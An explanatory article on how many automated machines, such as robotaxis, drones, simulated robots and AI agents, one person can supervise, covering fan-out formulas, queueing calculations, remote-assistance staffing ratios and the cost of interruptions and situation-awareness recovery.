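# How Many Machines Can One Person Supervise? From One Operator per Machine to One Supervisor per Fleet

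## What does it mean for one person to supervise many machines?

A machine that does most of its work unaided does not need its own operator. One controller can look after several driverless trains or mine trucks, one remote worker can help many robotaxis (taxis with no driver on board), and one programmer can run several AI agents (programs that carry out long computer tasks by themselves) at once. A person's supervisory span is the number of automated units, such as trains, drones or software agents, that they are responsible for at the same time.

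Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, list lower costs, an extension of what people can do and a more effective system as benefits of having one person supervise many robots. They also note that most robot teams in real use at the time still needed several people for each robot. To reverse that ratio, engineers have to change the machine, which also changes the person's job.

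### From direct control to supervisory control

In direct control, a person continuously steers or commands one machine, while in supervisory control the machine runs itself and a person sets goals, watches and steps in. Much of the vocabulary comes from Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Goodrich (2013) quotes his 1992 definition of teleoperation, or operating a machine from a distance, as "direct and continuous control". Niemeyer (2016), in *Telerobotics*, treats direct and supervisory control as opposite ends of a range, so a real system may well fall between them.

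Sheridan took the term "supervisory control" from the management of people. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) describes a supervisor who gives staff general directions, which they turn into detailed actions before reporting back in summary. In supervisory control, a computer takes the place of the staff. Under the paper's strict definition, the computer closes the control loop itself by sensing the state of the world, acting, sensing the result and acting again, while the person sets the starting conditions and occasionally adjusts them. Under its looser definition, the computer need only process data for display or convert a command into detailed movements, without any feedback of its own. Only a machine that meets the strict definition can cope with new circumstances while nobody attends to it, so that definition is the one that matters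 when one person supervises many machines.

The idea grew out of work in the 1960s on machines far from their operators. Signals took so long to reach a distant vehicle or mechanical arm that continuous steering worked badly. In *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, Sheridan describes how supervisory control offered a way around the delay, and notes that it also lets one command station supervise many such machines.

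A remote driver's job changes as her car is automated. At first she drives it using a screen, a steering wheel and pedals. She cannot look away for more than a moment, so her span is one car. Then the car receives software that steers and brakes, and she watches the screen and takes over when the software makes a mistake. Her hands are free, but the car still depends on her to notice trouble, so any attention she gave a second car would be taken from this one. Later, engineers add software that detects situations the car cannot handle, brings it to a safe stop and sends her a request. Between requests she can now do other things, such as help other cars.

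Most of the gain in span comes with that last change, when the software, which was already driving, also takes over noticing problems. This creates a new risk, because if the software misreads a scene and detects no problem, it sends no request and nobody is watching. Robotaxi companies accept this risk openly. *Advice, not control* (2026), a statement by Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, explains that the company's remote staff do not continuously monitor any vehicle and only respond to requests. The car alone is responsible for avoiding collisions.

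Sheridan and Hennessy divide the supervisor's work into a cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the experience. In *Automation*, Sheridan lists diagnosis as a separate function between monitoring and intervening. A supervisor who waits for requests does almost no monitoring but more diagnosis, because she has not seen how each problem arose.

A person who supervises several machines must divide her attention among them. Crandall and Cummings describe two loops for every robot. In one, the robot senses and acts on its surroundings, and in the other, the person reads the robot's state and sends it commands. The robot's own loop can run all the time, but the person's loop with any one robot runs only while she attends to it, and during that time she neglects all the others. Sheridan and Hennessy conjectured in 1984, without data, that a wider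 span of control is one of the factors that increase the chance of losing control through a wrong action, unless the machines can interpret broad commands sensibly on the spot. Their conjecture is still a fair summary of why a wide span requires such capable machines.

### Who watches, and who answers

Two people who each "supervise thirty vehicles" may have quite different jobs, depending on whether they watch the vehicles or wait for requests, and whether they are assigned particular vehicles.

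A person may watch a fixed set of units from start to finish. Aircraft dispatchers work roughly like this, following a flight throughout its journey. US Senator Edward Markey drew a comparison with dispatchers in February 2026, when he sent questions about remote staff to seven companies that operate self-driving vehicles. Waymo rejected the comparison on this point in its reply. When a person supervises this way, every added unit takes attention even when nothing goes wrong.

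A person may instead be assigned a fixed set of machines that alert her when they need attention. In Crandall and Cummings's experiment, each participant had a team of simulated robots and eight minutes to clear as many objects as possible from a maze. Warning signs on the screen showed which robots had reached their goals, had found an object and needed help identifying it, were carrying an object without orders to leave, or, in the last minute, were still inside. A robot with no sign was making satisfactory progress. The participant could control only one robot at a time, so if two needed her at the same time, one stood idle. In a workplace organized this way, the second robot would stand idle even if a colleague had nothing to do.

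A pool removes that waste because its members take the next request from any unit in the fleet. Waymo's agents advise a car, usually within seconds, and return to the pool. Tesla's reply describes software that assigns queued help requests to operators, who cannot connect to a car at will. The drawback is that a pool member has probably never seen the car before and needs time to work out its situation from scratch.

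The agents in a real pool are also not fully interchangeable. Waymo sends a request only to an agent with the right certification, and only a specially trained team in the United States handles collisions and dealings with the police. About half of its agents work in the Philippines and cannot take those cases. A pool of 70 therefore works partly like several smaller pools.

### What a published ratio counts

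Waymo's figures are the best known. It has about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent. This is a fleet ratio, the number of units in the fleet divided by the number of supervisors on duty, and it is easy to mistake for a supervisory span. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the 70 agents as "overseeing" the 3,000 cars, but by Waymo's own account nobody oversees 43 cars or any particular car.

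In a ratio of vehicles to supervisors, the number of vehicles is easier to inflate. A fleet includes cars that are charging, being washed or waiting for repair, and these rarely need remote help. Waymo's statement gives the size of its fleet but not the number of cars on the road at any one time. It also gives the distance driven, more than four million miles a week, which parked cars don't affect. If 70 agents are on duty round the clock, that is about 340 miles of driving for each hour an agent works.

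Comparisons between countries have the same problem. According to Human Progress (2026), Chinese regulators long required roughly one remote safety operator for every three vehicles on the road, a rule they have since loosened. The site compares this with Waymo's 70 and 3,000 to show how far ahead Waymo is. But the Chinese rule is a legal minimum based on vehicles on the road, while Waymo's figures describe a company's practice and count its whole fleet. Waymo may well be far ahead, but these figures cannot establish by how much.

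The ratio of vehicles to supervisors depends on whether it counts everyone employed or only those on duty. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), the driverless truck company's reply to the senator, describes the shifts of its remote specialists. They work 12 hours a day, alternating between four days on with three off and three days on with four off. That averages 42 hours a week, so staffing one position for all 168 hours of the week takes four employees, before allowing for holidays and illness. The ratio of vehicles to employees would therefore be a quarter of the ratio of vehicles to people on duty. The on-duty count also slightly overstates how many people are supervising at any moment, because staff take breaks; May Mobility's reply mentions ten minutes for every 75 worked.

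The ratio also omits the field crews, customer service and maintenance staff who keep the cars running. Waymo describes its remote agents as a relatively small portion of the staff behind its fleet. Moving work between remote agents and these other groups can change the ratio without changing the total effort. If a company sends a crew to collect a car that an agent might have guided around an obstacle, its remote staff look more productive. Counting vehicles with a person on board also distorts the ratio. Senator Markey's office (2026) argues that a fully driverless vehicle needs far stricter remote safeguards than one with a human backup at the wheel, which implies that the two kinds of fleet should not share a ratio.

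A hypothetical company owns 600 robotaxis. At three o'clock on a Wednesday, 360 of them are on the road and 10 remote assistants are at their screens. Another 35 people are on duty in field crews, customer service and the depots.

| What the company counts | Division | Vehicles per person |
|---|---|---|
| Whole fleet, remote assistants on duty | 600 ÷ 10 | 60 |
| Vehicles on the road, remote assistants on duty | 360 ÷ 10 | 36 |
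| Vehicles on the road, all operating staff on duty | 360 ÷ 45 | 8 |

All three figures are correct. An advertisement would probably use 60. Someone who wants to know how busy the assistants are should start from 36, and an investor who wants to know how much labour the service still needs should use 8.

### How often, how long, and how long it can wait

Even the figure of 36 does not show whether the assistants are overworked or bored. Suppose each car on the road needs a person once an hour and each case takes half a minute. The 360 cars then create 180 minutes of work every hour, enough to occupy three people completely. With ten on duty, their utilisation, the share of their time spent on cases, is 30 percent. The company might still have good reason to keep all ten, because requests bunch together and a car stopped in a traffic lane needs an answer quickly, though one in a parking bay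 could wait.

The number of machines one person can supervise depends on how often a machine needs a person, how long the person takes each time, and how long the machine can safely wait. The same quantities apply to cars, trains and AI agents, though the values differ enormously.

Outsiders know least about how often robotaxis get remote help. The Swedish trade outlet etn.se, in *Ingen vill berätta hur ofta robotaxi får hjälp* ("Nobody wants to say how often robotaxis get help"), reports that all seven companies declined to tell the senator. Missy Cummings, co-author of the maze experiment and now at George Mason University, says openness would make clear "how not-capable these systems really are", as quoted in Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely*. May Mobility argues that companies do not measure in a standard way, so the numbers "aren't comparable". That argument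 suits the company, but it has some merit. Waymo reports that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests themselves before an agent answers, so a count of requests sent and a count of answers used would differ widely for the same car on the same day.

Crandall and Cummings define interaction time, for a single robot, as the time an operator needs to understand the robot's situation, decide what to tell it and enter the command. They admit that it is difficult to measure because it begins with the operator's thinking, which can't be observed directly. Researchers use interaction time and neglect time (how long a robot performs acceptably without attention) to estimate fan-out, the number of robots one person can handle.

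Waiting begins when a unit needs help and everyone is busy. In a companion paper, *Developing Performance Metrics for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Crandall and Cummings (2007) distinguish this waiting from the time a robot loses because the operator has not noticed that it needs help. More staff can shorten the queue, but better alerts are more likely to reduce the time lost to unnoticed problems.

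How much a wait matters depends on what the machine does in the meantime. Aurora requires that a truck stay safe even if no specialist responds, for instance by pulling off the freeway. According to Motional's reply to the senator, its robotaxis stop and remain stopped, and the company may send someone to the car if remote advice cannot solve the problem. The car then waits until that person arrives, however many remote assistants are available.

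## How is the number of machines one person can handle calculated?

Suppose a machine works unaided for 20 minutes on average and then needs one minute of a person's attention. The usual estimate of how many such machines one person can handle uses only those two numbers and comes to 21. Researchers have since found several reasons why real supervisors can handle fewer.

### Neglect time divided by interaction time, plus one

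The estimate dates from 2003, when Olsen and Goodrich, two computer scientists at Brigham Young University, looked for a way to measure how much more a robot lets its user do with the same attention. Their paper, *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, starts from the decline in a robot's performance once its user turns away. Its example is a simple robot that travels in whatever compass direction its user sets and stops when it meets a tree or a rock. On any one trip, the robot works perfectly until it stops. But obstacles lie at different distances on different trips, so performance averaged over many trips declines gradually as the time since the last command grows. Neglect time is the time from the last command until this average falls to the lowest level the user will accept.

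The user then spends the interaction time getting the robot going again. A machine that runs for 20 minutes and takes up one claims one minute in every 21, or just under 5 percent of her time. Olsen and Goodrich call this share the robot attention demand, and fan-out is one divided by that share:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

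For this machine, the number is 20 ÷ 1 + 1 = 21. For a remote driver, whose neglect time is close to zero, it is 1.

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, explain that the "plus one" is the first machine the person attends to. While it runs for its 20 minutes, she has time to attend to 20 others for a minute each, and she gets back to it just as its time runs out. Crandall and colleagues treat the result as an upper bound, and it applies only to identical machines that work independently of one another.

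For a mixed fleet, they replace the formula with a test of whether each machine's neglect time is long enough for the person to deal with all the others. A fleet can fail this test even if its total workload is low. For example, a drone might tolerate three minutes without attention and then need ten seconds, while a truck runs for four hours and then needs five minutes. Together they take up about 7 percent of a supervisor's time, but the five minutes she spends on the truck are longer than the drone can go without attention.

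Neglect time also depends on the performance the user requires, since a higher standard means going back to each machine sooner. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a designer can lengthen it by slowing the robot down, because a slow robot takes longer to reach an obstacle. A smarter robot can even lower fan-out. If it runs for hours but accepts instructions only in formal logic, writing those instructions may take more time than its independence saves.

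### Why neglect time comes out too long

Olsen and Wood tested the formula in *Fan-out* (2004) with simulated robots that searched mazes. They first measured neglect time without a user, by giving a robot a random starting point and goal and timing it until it arrived or got stuck. These times were much longer than the neglect times they saw on videotapes of people using the robots. Users redirected robots early when they saw them heading for dead ends. Users also gave the robots short trips because they doubted that the robots could get past small obstacles by themselves. And a robot often kept moving while its user was still watching it, so the user was not free the whole time it was working.

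Olsen and Wood therefore replaced neglect time with activity time, which runs from a user's command until the robot stops making progress or gets another command. Fan-out becomes activity time divided by interaction time, without adding one. The two formulas give the same result when a robot keeps working while the person deals with it, because its activity time then includes the interaction time. If the robot stands still during the interaction, its activity time is only the neglect time, and the machine in the example has a fan-out of 20 instead of 21. The difference is trivial there, but a machine that needs a minute of help after every minute of work has a fan-out of one instead of two.

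The researchers could not time the interaction directly, so they calculated it from activity time and fan-out. They gave each person 18 robots, more than anyone could use, and counted at regular intervals how many were moving. The average count was the fan-out, and dividing activity time by fan-out gave the interaction time. Because this calculation assumes the formula is correct, it could not also test the formula. For that, they used three types of robot with identical controls, reasoning that the computed interaction time should be the same for all three.

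Olsen and Wood had eight people compete for prize money by guiding robots through mazes, because some students in earlier sessions, who were paid simply to take part, had not tried very hard. The simplest robots stopped at the first obstacle, the second type bounced off and carried on, and the third planned a path around obstacles within range of its sensors. The planning robots stayed active more than three times as long after each command as the simplest ones, and their fan-out, the average number that one person kept moving, was 5.1 compared with 1.5. The computed interaction times for the three types were 3.06, 2.77 and 2.88, with no statistically significant difference. When there were fewer obstacles, the planning robots' fan-out rose to 9.1. When people had a smaller display and had to scroll, interaction time rose by between 25 and 46 percent and the same robots' fan-out fell to 4.0.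 One robot can therefore have quite different fan-outs on different screens or in different surroundings.

The formula did less well when Olsen and Wood varied the robots' speed. When the bouncing robots moved five times as fast, they ran into trouble sooner than at the slowest setting, and fan-out dropped from 4.4 to 1.6. Computed interaction time also dropped, from 3.5 to 2.5, although the controls had not changed. Olsen and Wood attribute this to people spending less time choosing between robots and remembering what each was doing when fewer are in play. If so, interaction time grows with the number of machines, and a value measured with one machine will overestimate how many a person can handle.

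A high fan-out is also a poor goal in itself. Multiplying the number of active robots by their speed gives a rough measure of the ground they covered. For the bouncing robots, this measure was 13 at the slowest speed and 24 at the fastest, so the robots covered the most ground when fan-out was lowest.

Two decades later, *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) returned to distrust and early intervention. It argues that neglect time mixes up how long a robot can work by itself with how long the person thinks it can. The robot's ability sets an upper limit, called the potential fan-out. The further a person's estimate is from the truth, the further her actual fan-out falls below that limit. In the paper's study, the two most common fan-out models overestimated how many robots people managed, and the new model came closer.

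A supervisor who trusts the 20-minute machine too little, believing it can run unattended for only ten minutes, returns to it after ten. This wastes her time and limits her fan-out to 11. If she trusts it too much and believes it can run for 30 minutes, it stands idle for ten before she returns. With 21 such machines in her care, only about 14 would be working at any moment.

Researchers studying how many machines one person can handle need to know how long the person expects each machine to work alone. *A Human Multi-Agent Teaming Testbed* (Perkins, Sevil and Johnson, 2025) describes a simulation that records this directly. A player sends robots to fetch keys and open locks before time runs out, and she estimates how long each robot will work alone. She cannot watch the robots continuously, but she sees timers counting down from her estimates. Every second, the program counts how many robots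 are active. In the first version, the robots only travel in straight lines and handle keys, so the program can calculate exactly how long each could have kept working alone.

A later study, *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025), tested the new model in a new, less predictable setting and again found it more accurate than two older ones. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, reports three experiments that support the same conclusion and adds a case the older formulas do not cover, in which the operator sends one command to a whole group of robots. This allows a larger team, but the operator sees less of what each robot is doing and has less control over it. All of this work comes from one group of researchers, though it fits what Olsen and Wood saw on their videotapes.

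### Machines that wait for help

So far the calculation includes only the time when a machine works and the time when a person attends to it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add two delays to the interaction time, the wait for a busy supervisor and the time before she notices a problem:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

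One minute of waiting per case would cut the fan-out of the example machine from 21 to 11.

To measure how much waiting there is, an experiment had twelve people, nine of them officers or officer cadets, supervise four simulated drones each on missions against enemy air defences. The drones flew a prepared plan, and the operators changed it when targets or threats changed. Three people used each of four versions of the planning software. The most basic showed the schedule as a table. Another highlighted periods when several drones would need the operator at the same time and suggested changes. The most automated version armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. Everyone did two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that forced a change of plan and one with 13.

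Operators spent 82 seconds on average working on a drone's problem, and drones spent 35 seconds in the queue. Problems that the operator had not noticed caused delays of 264 seconds. These made up 63 percent of all delay in the easier session and 72 percent in the harder one. When Cummings and Mitchell put the waits from the harder session into their formula, the predicted capacity fell by 36 percent with the most automated software and by up to 67 percent with the other versions. The people who received suggestions struggled badly because they became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the drones.

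The study had three people per version, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, and Cummings and Mitchell say that the small number of participants limits how far the results generalize. Their measure of unnoticed problems is also rough. They counted a problem as unnoticed when it was present and the operator was doing nothing, so an operator who was thinking hard without touching the mouse would count as unaware. The time an operator needs to get her bearings after she turns to a drone is a separate delay, which they could not isolate from the rest of the interaction.

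The formula also counts some time twice. While one drone waits in the queue, the operator is working on another, and the formula already includes that work as the other drone's interaction time. Counting it again as waiting makes the estimate cautious, which suits its purpose as a realistic upper limit rather than an exact prediction. The harder problem is that the length of the queue depends on how many machines the operator has, so waits from an experiment with four drones don't show how long a fifth or a tenth would wait.

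### The supervisor as a repairer with a queue

A factory with one repairer and many machines has the same problem. Operations researchers call it machine interference, because a breakdown in one machine delays the repair of the next. Gao, Cummings and Solovey, in *Modeling Teamwork in Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, describe how researchers apply such queueing models to robots, with requests for help as the customers and operators as the servers. Unlike in a shop's queue, fewer machines are left to make new requests as more of them wait, because a stopped machine cannot stop again. Gao and colleagues build this into their simulation by allowing each source of requests only one open request at a time.

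This example uses the 20-minute machine again, but its times now vary at random. It runs for 20 minutes on average, and however long it has been running, it is equally likely to stop in the next minute. Cases take one minute on average and vary in the same way. The supervisor has ten machines and handles cases in order of arrival.

While all ten are running, one of them stops every two minutes on average. When one has stopped, she gets it going again in one minute on average. Over a long period, the number of times the group goes from "none stopped" to "one stopped" has to match the number of times it goes back. That is possible only if "one stopped" occurs 10/20 as often as "none stopped". With one machine out of action, nine can still stop, so "two stopped" occurs 9/20 as often as "one stopped", then "three stopped" 8/20 as often as "two stopped", and so on. If the first of these counts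 as 1, the total is

1 + 0.5 + 0.225 + 0.09 + 0.0315 + … = 1.859

Nothing is stopped for 1 ÷ 1.859, or 54 percent, of the time, and she is busy for the other 46 percent.

The waiting time follows from this. If she is busy 46.2 percent of the time with one-minute cases, she finishes 0.462 cases a minute, so each of her ten machines is handled once every 10 ÷ 0.462 = 21.64 minutes. The machine runs for 20 of those minutes, its case takes one, and it waits for the remaining 0.64 minutes, or about 39 seconds. This table shows the results of the same calculation for other numbers of machines.

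| Machines | Supervisor busy | Average wait of a stopped machine | Machines running on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46% | 0.6 min | 9.2 |
| 15 | 67% | 1.4 min | 13.4 |
| 20 | 84% | 2.8 min | 16.8 |
| 21 | 87% | 3.2 min | 17.4 |
| 30 | 99% | 9.3 min | 19.8 |

The simple fan-out formula gives 21 machines. If every machine ran for exactly 20 minutes, every case took exactly one minute and the stops were evenly spaced, none of the 21 would ever wait. With random times, several machines sometimes stop close together, and the supervisor cannot use the quiet spells beforehand to get ahead. As a result, a stopped machine waits more than three minutes for help that takes one minute, and between three and four machines are out of action at any time.

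Going from 21 to 30 machines adds only about two and a half running machines, because most of the extra ones wait in the queue. There is also a good deal of variation around the averages. When a machine stops, the supervisor is already busy 42 percent of the time with ten machines and 81 percent of the time with 20.

The table shows no fixed limit, so someone has to decide how long a machine may wait. If the average wait must stay under one minute, the supervisor can handle 12 machines, and if three minutes is acceptable, she can handle 20. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators who were busy more than 70 percent of the time performed significantly worse, and a 70 percent limit would allow 15. Their own formula, using the waits from this queue, gives 11, about half the simple fan-out, even without counting the time lost when a problem goes unnoticed. All these figures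 depend on machines stopping independently of one another. When many stop at once for the same reason, the waits are far longer.

### Why a pool does better than separate desks

Two supervisors with 20 of these machines could take ten each or share them all. If they take ten each, all of a supervisor's machines are running 54 percent of the time, and two or more are stopped 19 percent of the time, leaving at least one waiting. The chance that one supervisor is idle while a machine waits for the other is therefore 2 × 0.54 × 0.19, or about a fifth.

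If they share the machines, this never happens. The average wait drops from 39 seconds to 13, and with four people sharing 40 machines it drops to about 3. The pair could instead take on more machines. With 29 between them, the average wait is 37 seconds, still slightly less than at separate desks, and each supervisor covers 14.5 machines instead of ten. Gao and colleagues cite a general proof that, for this type of random arrival and service time, one shared queue has a shorter average wait than a separate queue for each server.

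The proof holds only if cases take equally long under both arrangements, and a pool member who does not know the machine probably needs longer. With 20 machines and two people, sharing no longer reduces the time machines spend out of action if it makes each case about 13 seconds longer. Larger pools can absorb a longer delay, but at ten machines per person even an enormous pool can save only the 39 seconds of waiting, so it loses its advantage if each case takes 39 seconds longer. Which arrangement is better therefore depends on how long people need to familiarize themselves with a machine.

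Differences measured in experiments have been smaller than the calculated ones. Gao and colleagues had 24 pairs of people search for disaster victims, each pair using 24 simulated robots. Half of the pairs divided the robots, twelve to each person, and the other half shared them. Pairs who shared had an advantage when partners helped each other, but the researchers caution that the choice also depends on factors such as how much operators differ in ability and how hard each one works. An earlier study that they cite found no significant difference in performance, only a slightly lower workload for teams that shared.

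Dividing the work by type of machine may also help. In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo had pairs of people look for bombs inside buildings with one type of simulated robot and for mines outdoors with another. The more unevenly partners split the mine-sweeping robots, the more mines they found (correlation 0.89). There was no such link for bombs. The mine-sweepers could search an area by themselves, while the bomb robots needed close attention, so the value of specialists may depend on the kind of machine.

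### The case for spare capacity

Goodrich's group also used this experiment to argue that supervisors should have fewer machines than they can manage. Sixteen people worked alone and 32 worked in pairs. Each member of a pair kept over 35 percent fewer robots active than a person working alone. When both types of robot were in use, pair members answered 42 percent more of the questions that a simulated commander sent them, and they reported less mental effort and time pressure. Whetten and colleagues conclude that pair members had spare capacity and that controlling fewer robots did not worsen their performance.

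The second half of that conclusion is weak. Members of pairs found 3.6 bombs and 15 mines each, against 5 bombs and 28 mines for people working alone. The difference in bombs was not statistically significant, but only eight people did the bomb task alone. Whetten and colleagues attribute both results to the task. They say that six bomb robots and five buildings did not provide enough work for two people, and that once a pair had cleared the mines near the entrances, the rest were hard to find. That is plausible, but it also means that the experiment could not measure the value of the pairs' spare capacity.

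The group then simulated robots whose performance rises steadily while the operator attends to each one and falls steadily while she does not. An operator at full fan-out returns to each robot only when its performance has fallen to the lowest acceptable level. An operator with time to spare can return sooner and push its performance higher. With robots that allowed a fan-out of ten, total performance was highest when half of the operator's capacity was free. Two operators with five robots each also did better than one operator with ten, even after the researchers deducted 20 percent from the pair's performance to account for coordination.

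The one-half figure comes largely from how they set up the simulation. With the values they chose, a robot under a fully loaded operator never exceeds a tenth of its best possible performance, so extra attention can improve it a lot. They acknowledge that the best amount of spare capacity depends on their assumptions and that they left out errors and the penalty for switching between robots. A machine that either runs normally or stops altogether would gain nothing from an early visit.

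With machines like that, leaving a supervisor spare time keeps the queue of stopped machines short. A supervisor with ten machines has nothing to do 54 percent of the time. If a manager fills that time with ten more machines, between seven and eight more will be running on average, but each machine that stops will wait more than four times as long.

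## What does it cost to turn attention to one machine among many?

In the examples so far, every case has taken one minute, whatever the supervisor was doing before. But a supervisor who turns to a machine she hasn't seen for an hour must first work out what it is doing, and the one-minute figure may leave that time out. She may also miss something that happened while she was looking elsewhere.

A robotaxi assistant might be halfway through one case when a second car, which nobody has looked at for an hour, urgently needs help. She has to leave the first case, find the second car, work out its situation, decide what to tell it, and return to the first. Real procedures have more steps. In *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025), experts described an operator who receives a notification, checks and confirms it, connects to the vehicle, and assesses the scene before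 she acts on the problem. If she drives the vehicle herself, she then has to bring it back to a safe state, ask it to resume driving, and watch it until the connection ends.

### Returning to an interrupted task

Psychologists have measured the last step, going back to the first case, more precisely than the others. They call the delay before a person restarts an interrupted task the resumption lag. In *Task Interruption*, Altmann and Trafton reported a lag of 3.8 seconds, compared with 1.9 seconds between actions without an interruption.

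Altmann and Trafton (2007), in *Timecourse of recovery from task interruption*, used a larger experiment to measure what happens after that first action. In it, 375 students played a computer game, supplying tanks with fuel and munitions and sending them against enemy positions. About a dozen times in each 20-minute session, the game disappeared and the student had to classify objects on a simulated radar screen for 30 to 45 seconds. Across more than 13,000 interruptions, students sped up gradually over their first ten actions back in the game, which took about 15 seconds. They lost a total of four to five seconds per interruption.

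Altmann and Trafton explain this as a chain of memories. Recalling the first step of a plan helps a player recall the second, and recalling both helps her recall the third. In their model, the time for each action is a constant multiplied by e to the power of minus A, where A is the help she gets from steps already recalled. If the link between neighbouring steps has a strength of 0.5, close to the value that fitted the data, A is 0 for the first action, then 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on towards 1. With a constant of four seconds, also close to the fitted value, the actions take 4.0, 2.4, 1.9 and 1.7 seconds and level off near 1.5. The extra time above that level adds up to about 4.3 seconds.

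Warning people beforehand helped only a little. Four more seconds of warning shortened the resumption lag by about one second, and students who could keep playing during the warning recovered no faster than those who saw a dark screen. In *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*, Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis (2008) tested interruptions of up to one minute and found that people took longer to resume after longer and more demanding ones.

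The time lost is small next to a one-minute case, but the game was easy to return to because it stood still during the interruption. A robotaxi's surroundings keep changing even if the car has stopped. An assistant who finishes each case before starting the next loses no time this way, though the second car has to wait.

### Understanding a scene from scratch

When the assistant turns to a car nobody has looked at for an hour, she has no train of thought to resume. Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021), in *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators*, point out that a remote operator "drops in" to a scene without having seen what led up to it. She has to build her situation awareness, meaning her knowledge of what is happening around the vehicle, what it means and what comes next, through cameras that give her fewer cues about depth and sound than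 a driver would have. But the vehicle's sensors may show her things a driver would miss.

How long a supervisor takes to turn her attention to a machine depends on how much she has to understand. Mutzenich and colleagues cite an experiment in which people watched short videos of a three-lane road and then reproduced the positions of the cars. They needed between 7 and 20 seconds of video to do this well, and 20 seconds or more to judge how fast the other cars were going. In other studies they cite, drivers took about 8 seconds to become aware of developing hazards and about 12 to feel safe enough to take over manual control.

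People in the driver's seat often act sooner than that. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of research on drivers taking over from automation, cites an analysis of 520 takeovers in which study averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. But a driver can grab the wheel or brake before she fully understands the scene. Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) estimated that visually distracted drivers need about 7 seconds to regain situation awareness. A remote assistant starts with less information, since she hasn't felt the car move or glanced at the road.

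The biggest difference in the figures Mutzenich and colleagues collected comes from whether the vehicle can report its problem. In field trials with semi-autonomous vehicles on several kinds of terrain, remote operators needed about 29 seconds to understand the situation when the vehicle reported that its plan had failed, for instance because the ground was too bumpy. They needed 162 seconds when it requested help but could not give a reason. These vehicles were not robotaxis, so the difference between the two figures matters more than either figure alone.

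Waymo says its agents can usually advise a car within seconds, and this may be how. An agent answering a narrow question, such as whether a lane is closed, only has to understand enough of the scene to answer it. If so, those response times are a poor guide to how long an agent needs when the car can't identify the problem.

### What recovery time does to the span

The machine that runs for 20 minutes and needs one minute of attention gave a fan-out of 21. If the supervisor also needs half a minute to recover her situation awareness, each case takes a minute and a half, and fan-out falls to 20 ÷ 1.5 + 1, or about 14. She can supervise about a third fewer machines, although each one is just as independent as before. The table repeats the calculation with some of the times researchers have measured, rounding fan-out down to whole machines.

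| Time added to each one-minute case | What people were doing in that time | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | – | 21 |
| 5 seconds | Resuming a game that had stood still | 19 |
| 20 seconds | Judging the speeds of other cars from video | 16 |
| 29 seconds | Understanding why a vehicle's plan had failed | 14 |
| 162 seconds | Working out a problem the vehicle could not explain | 6 |

These numbers are right only if the original minute excludes recovery. Crandall and Cummings's definition of interaction time includes the time an operator needs to understand the robot's situation. A measurement taken while a person switches among many machines therefore already includes recovery, but one taken with a single machine does not, because the operator never looks away for long. Estimates of how many machines one person can supervise are therefore likely to be too high if they come from a trial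 with a single vehicle.

Longer cases also lengthen the queue. If a supervisor has ten machines that stop at random, and each case takes her a minute and a half instead of a minute, she is busy 65 percent of the time instead of 46 percent. The average wait rises from 39 seconds to 102, more than two and a half times as long.

Recovery time also affects the choice between a pool and separate desks. When two people share 20 machines, an extra 13 seconds per case cancels the benefit of pooling, and given the times above, unfamiliarity could easily add more than that. But a person with her own ten machines also has to catch up on one she hasn't looked at for an hour. The pool is slower only by the time her memory of the machine would save, which may be little for a robotaxi in constantly changing traffic and a lot for a machine that has had the same fault all week.

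### Finding out what changed

A supervisor who returns to a display has to notice changes she did not see happen. In *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task* (St. John, Smallman and Manes, 2005), 35 people monitored a simulated airspace with about 50 aircraft and reported significant changes, such as an unknown plane crossing a range ring or turning towards their ship. Five times in each 15-minute session, the screen went blank for 30 seconds or two minutes while the aircraft kept moving.

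People who had only the map and data on selected aircraft took 17 seconds on average to report a change that happened while they watched, and 23 seconds to report one that happened while the screen was blank. The researchers did not count the blank period, so the extra six seconds came from having to infer the change from its result. The participants also missed many changes, including some that happened while they watched.

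Other participants had tools to help them catch up, with seven people to each tool. One tool replayed the missed period at 20 times normal speed. It was worse than no tool, because people spent time watching the replay and still had to spot the changes. After an interruption, they took 32 seconds to report a change and reported only half of the changes. Even so, they used the replay more than 30 times per session, as often at the end of the experiment as at the beginning. This suggests that supervisors' preferences are a poor guide to which display helps them.

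Another version marked each changed aircraft with a red triangle. People using it missed few changes, but they often had to guess the kind of change and made more errors than anyone else. The best tool was a table that listed the time, the aircraft and what had changed. Selecting a row highlighted the aircraft on the map. People with the table missed nothing and responded 57 percent faster than people with no tool. They took about one second to report a change they saw happen and ten to report one that happened during an interruption, mostly because they had several changes to report at once.

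The table worked so well only because the changes that mattered were defined in advance and its software detected every one. If a robotaxi misread a scene, the crucial change would be missing from the list. A supervisor who had learned to rely on the list might be less likely to look for the change herself.

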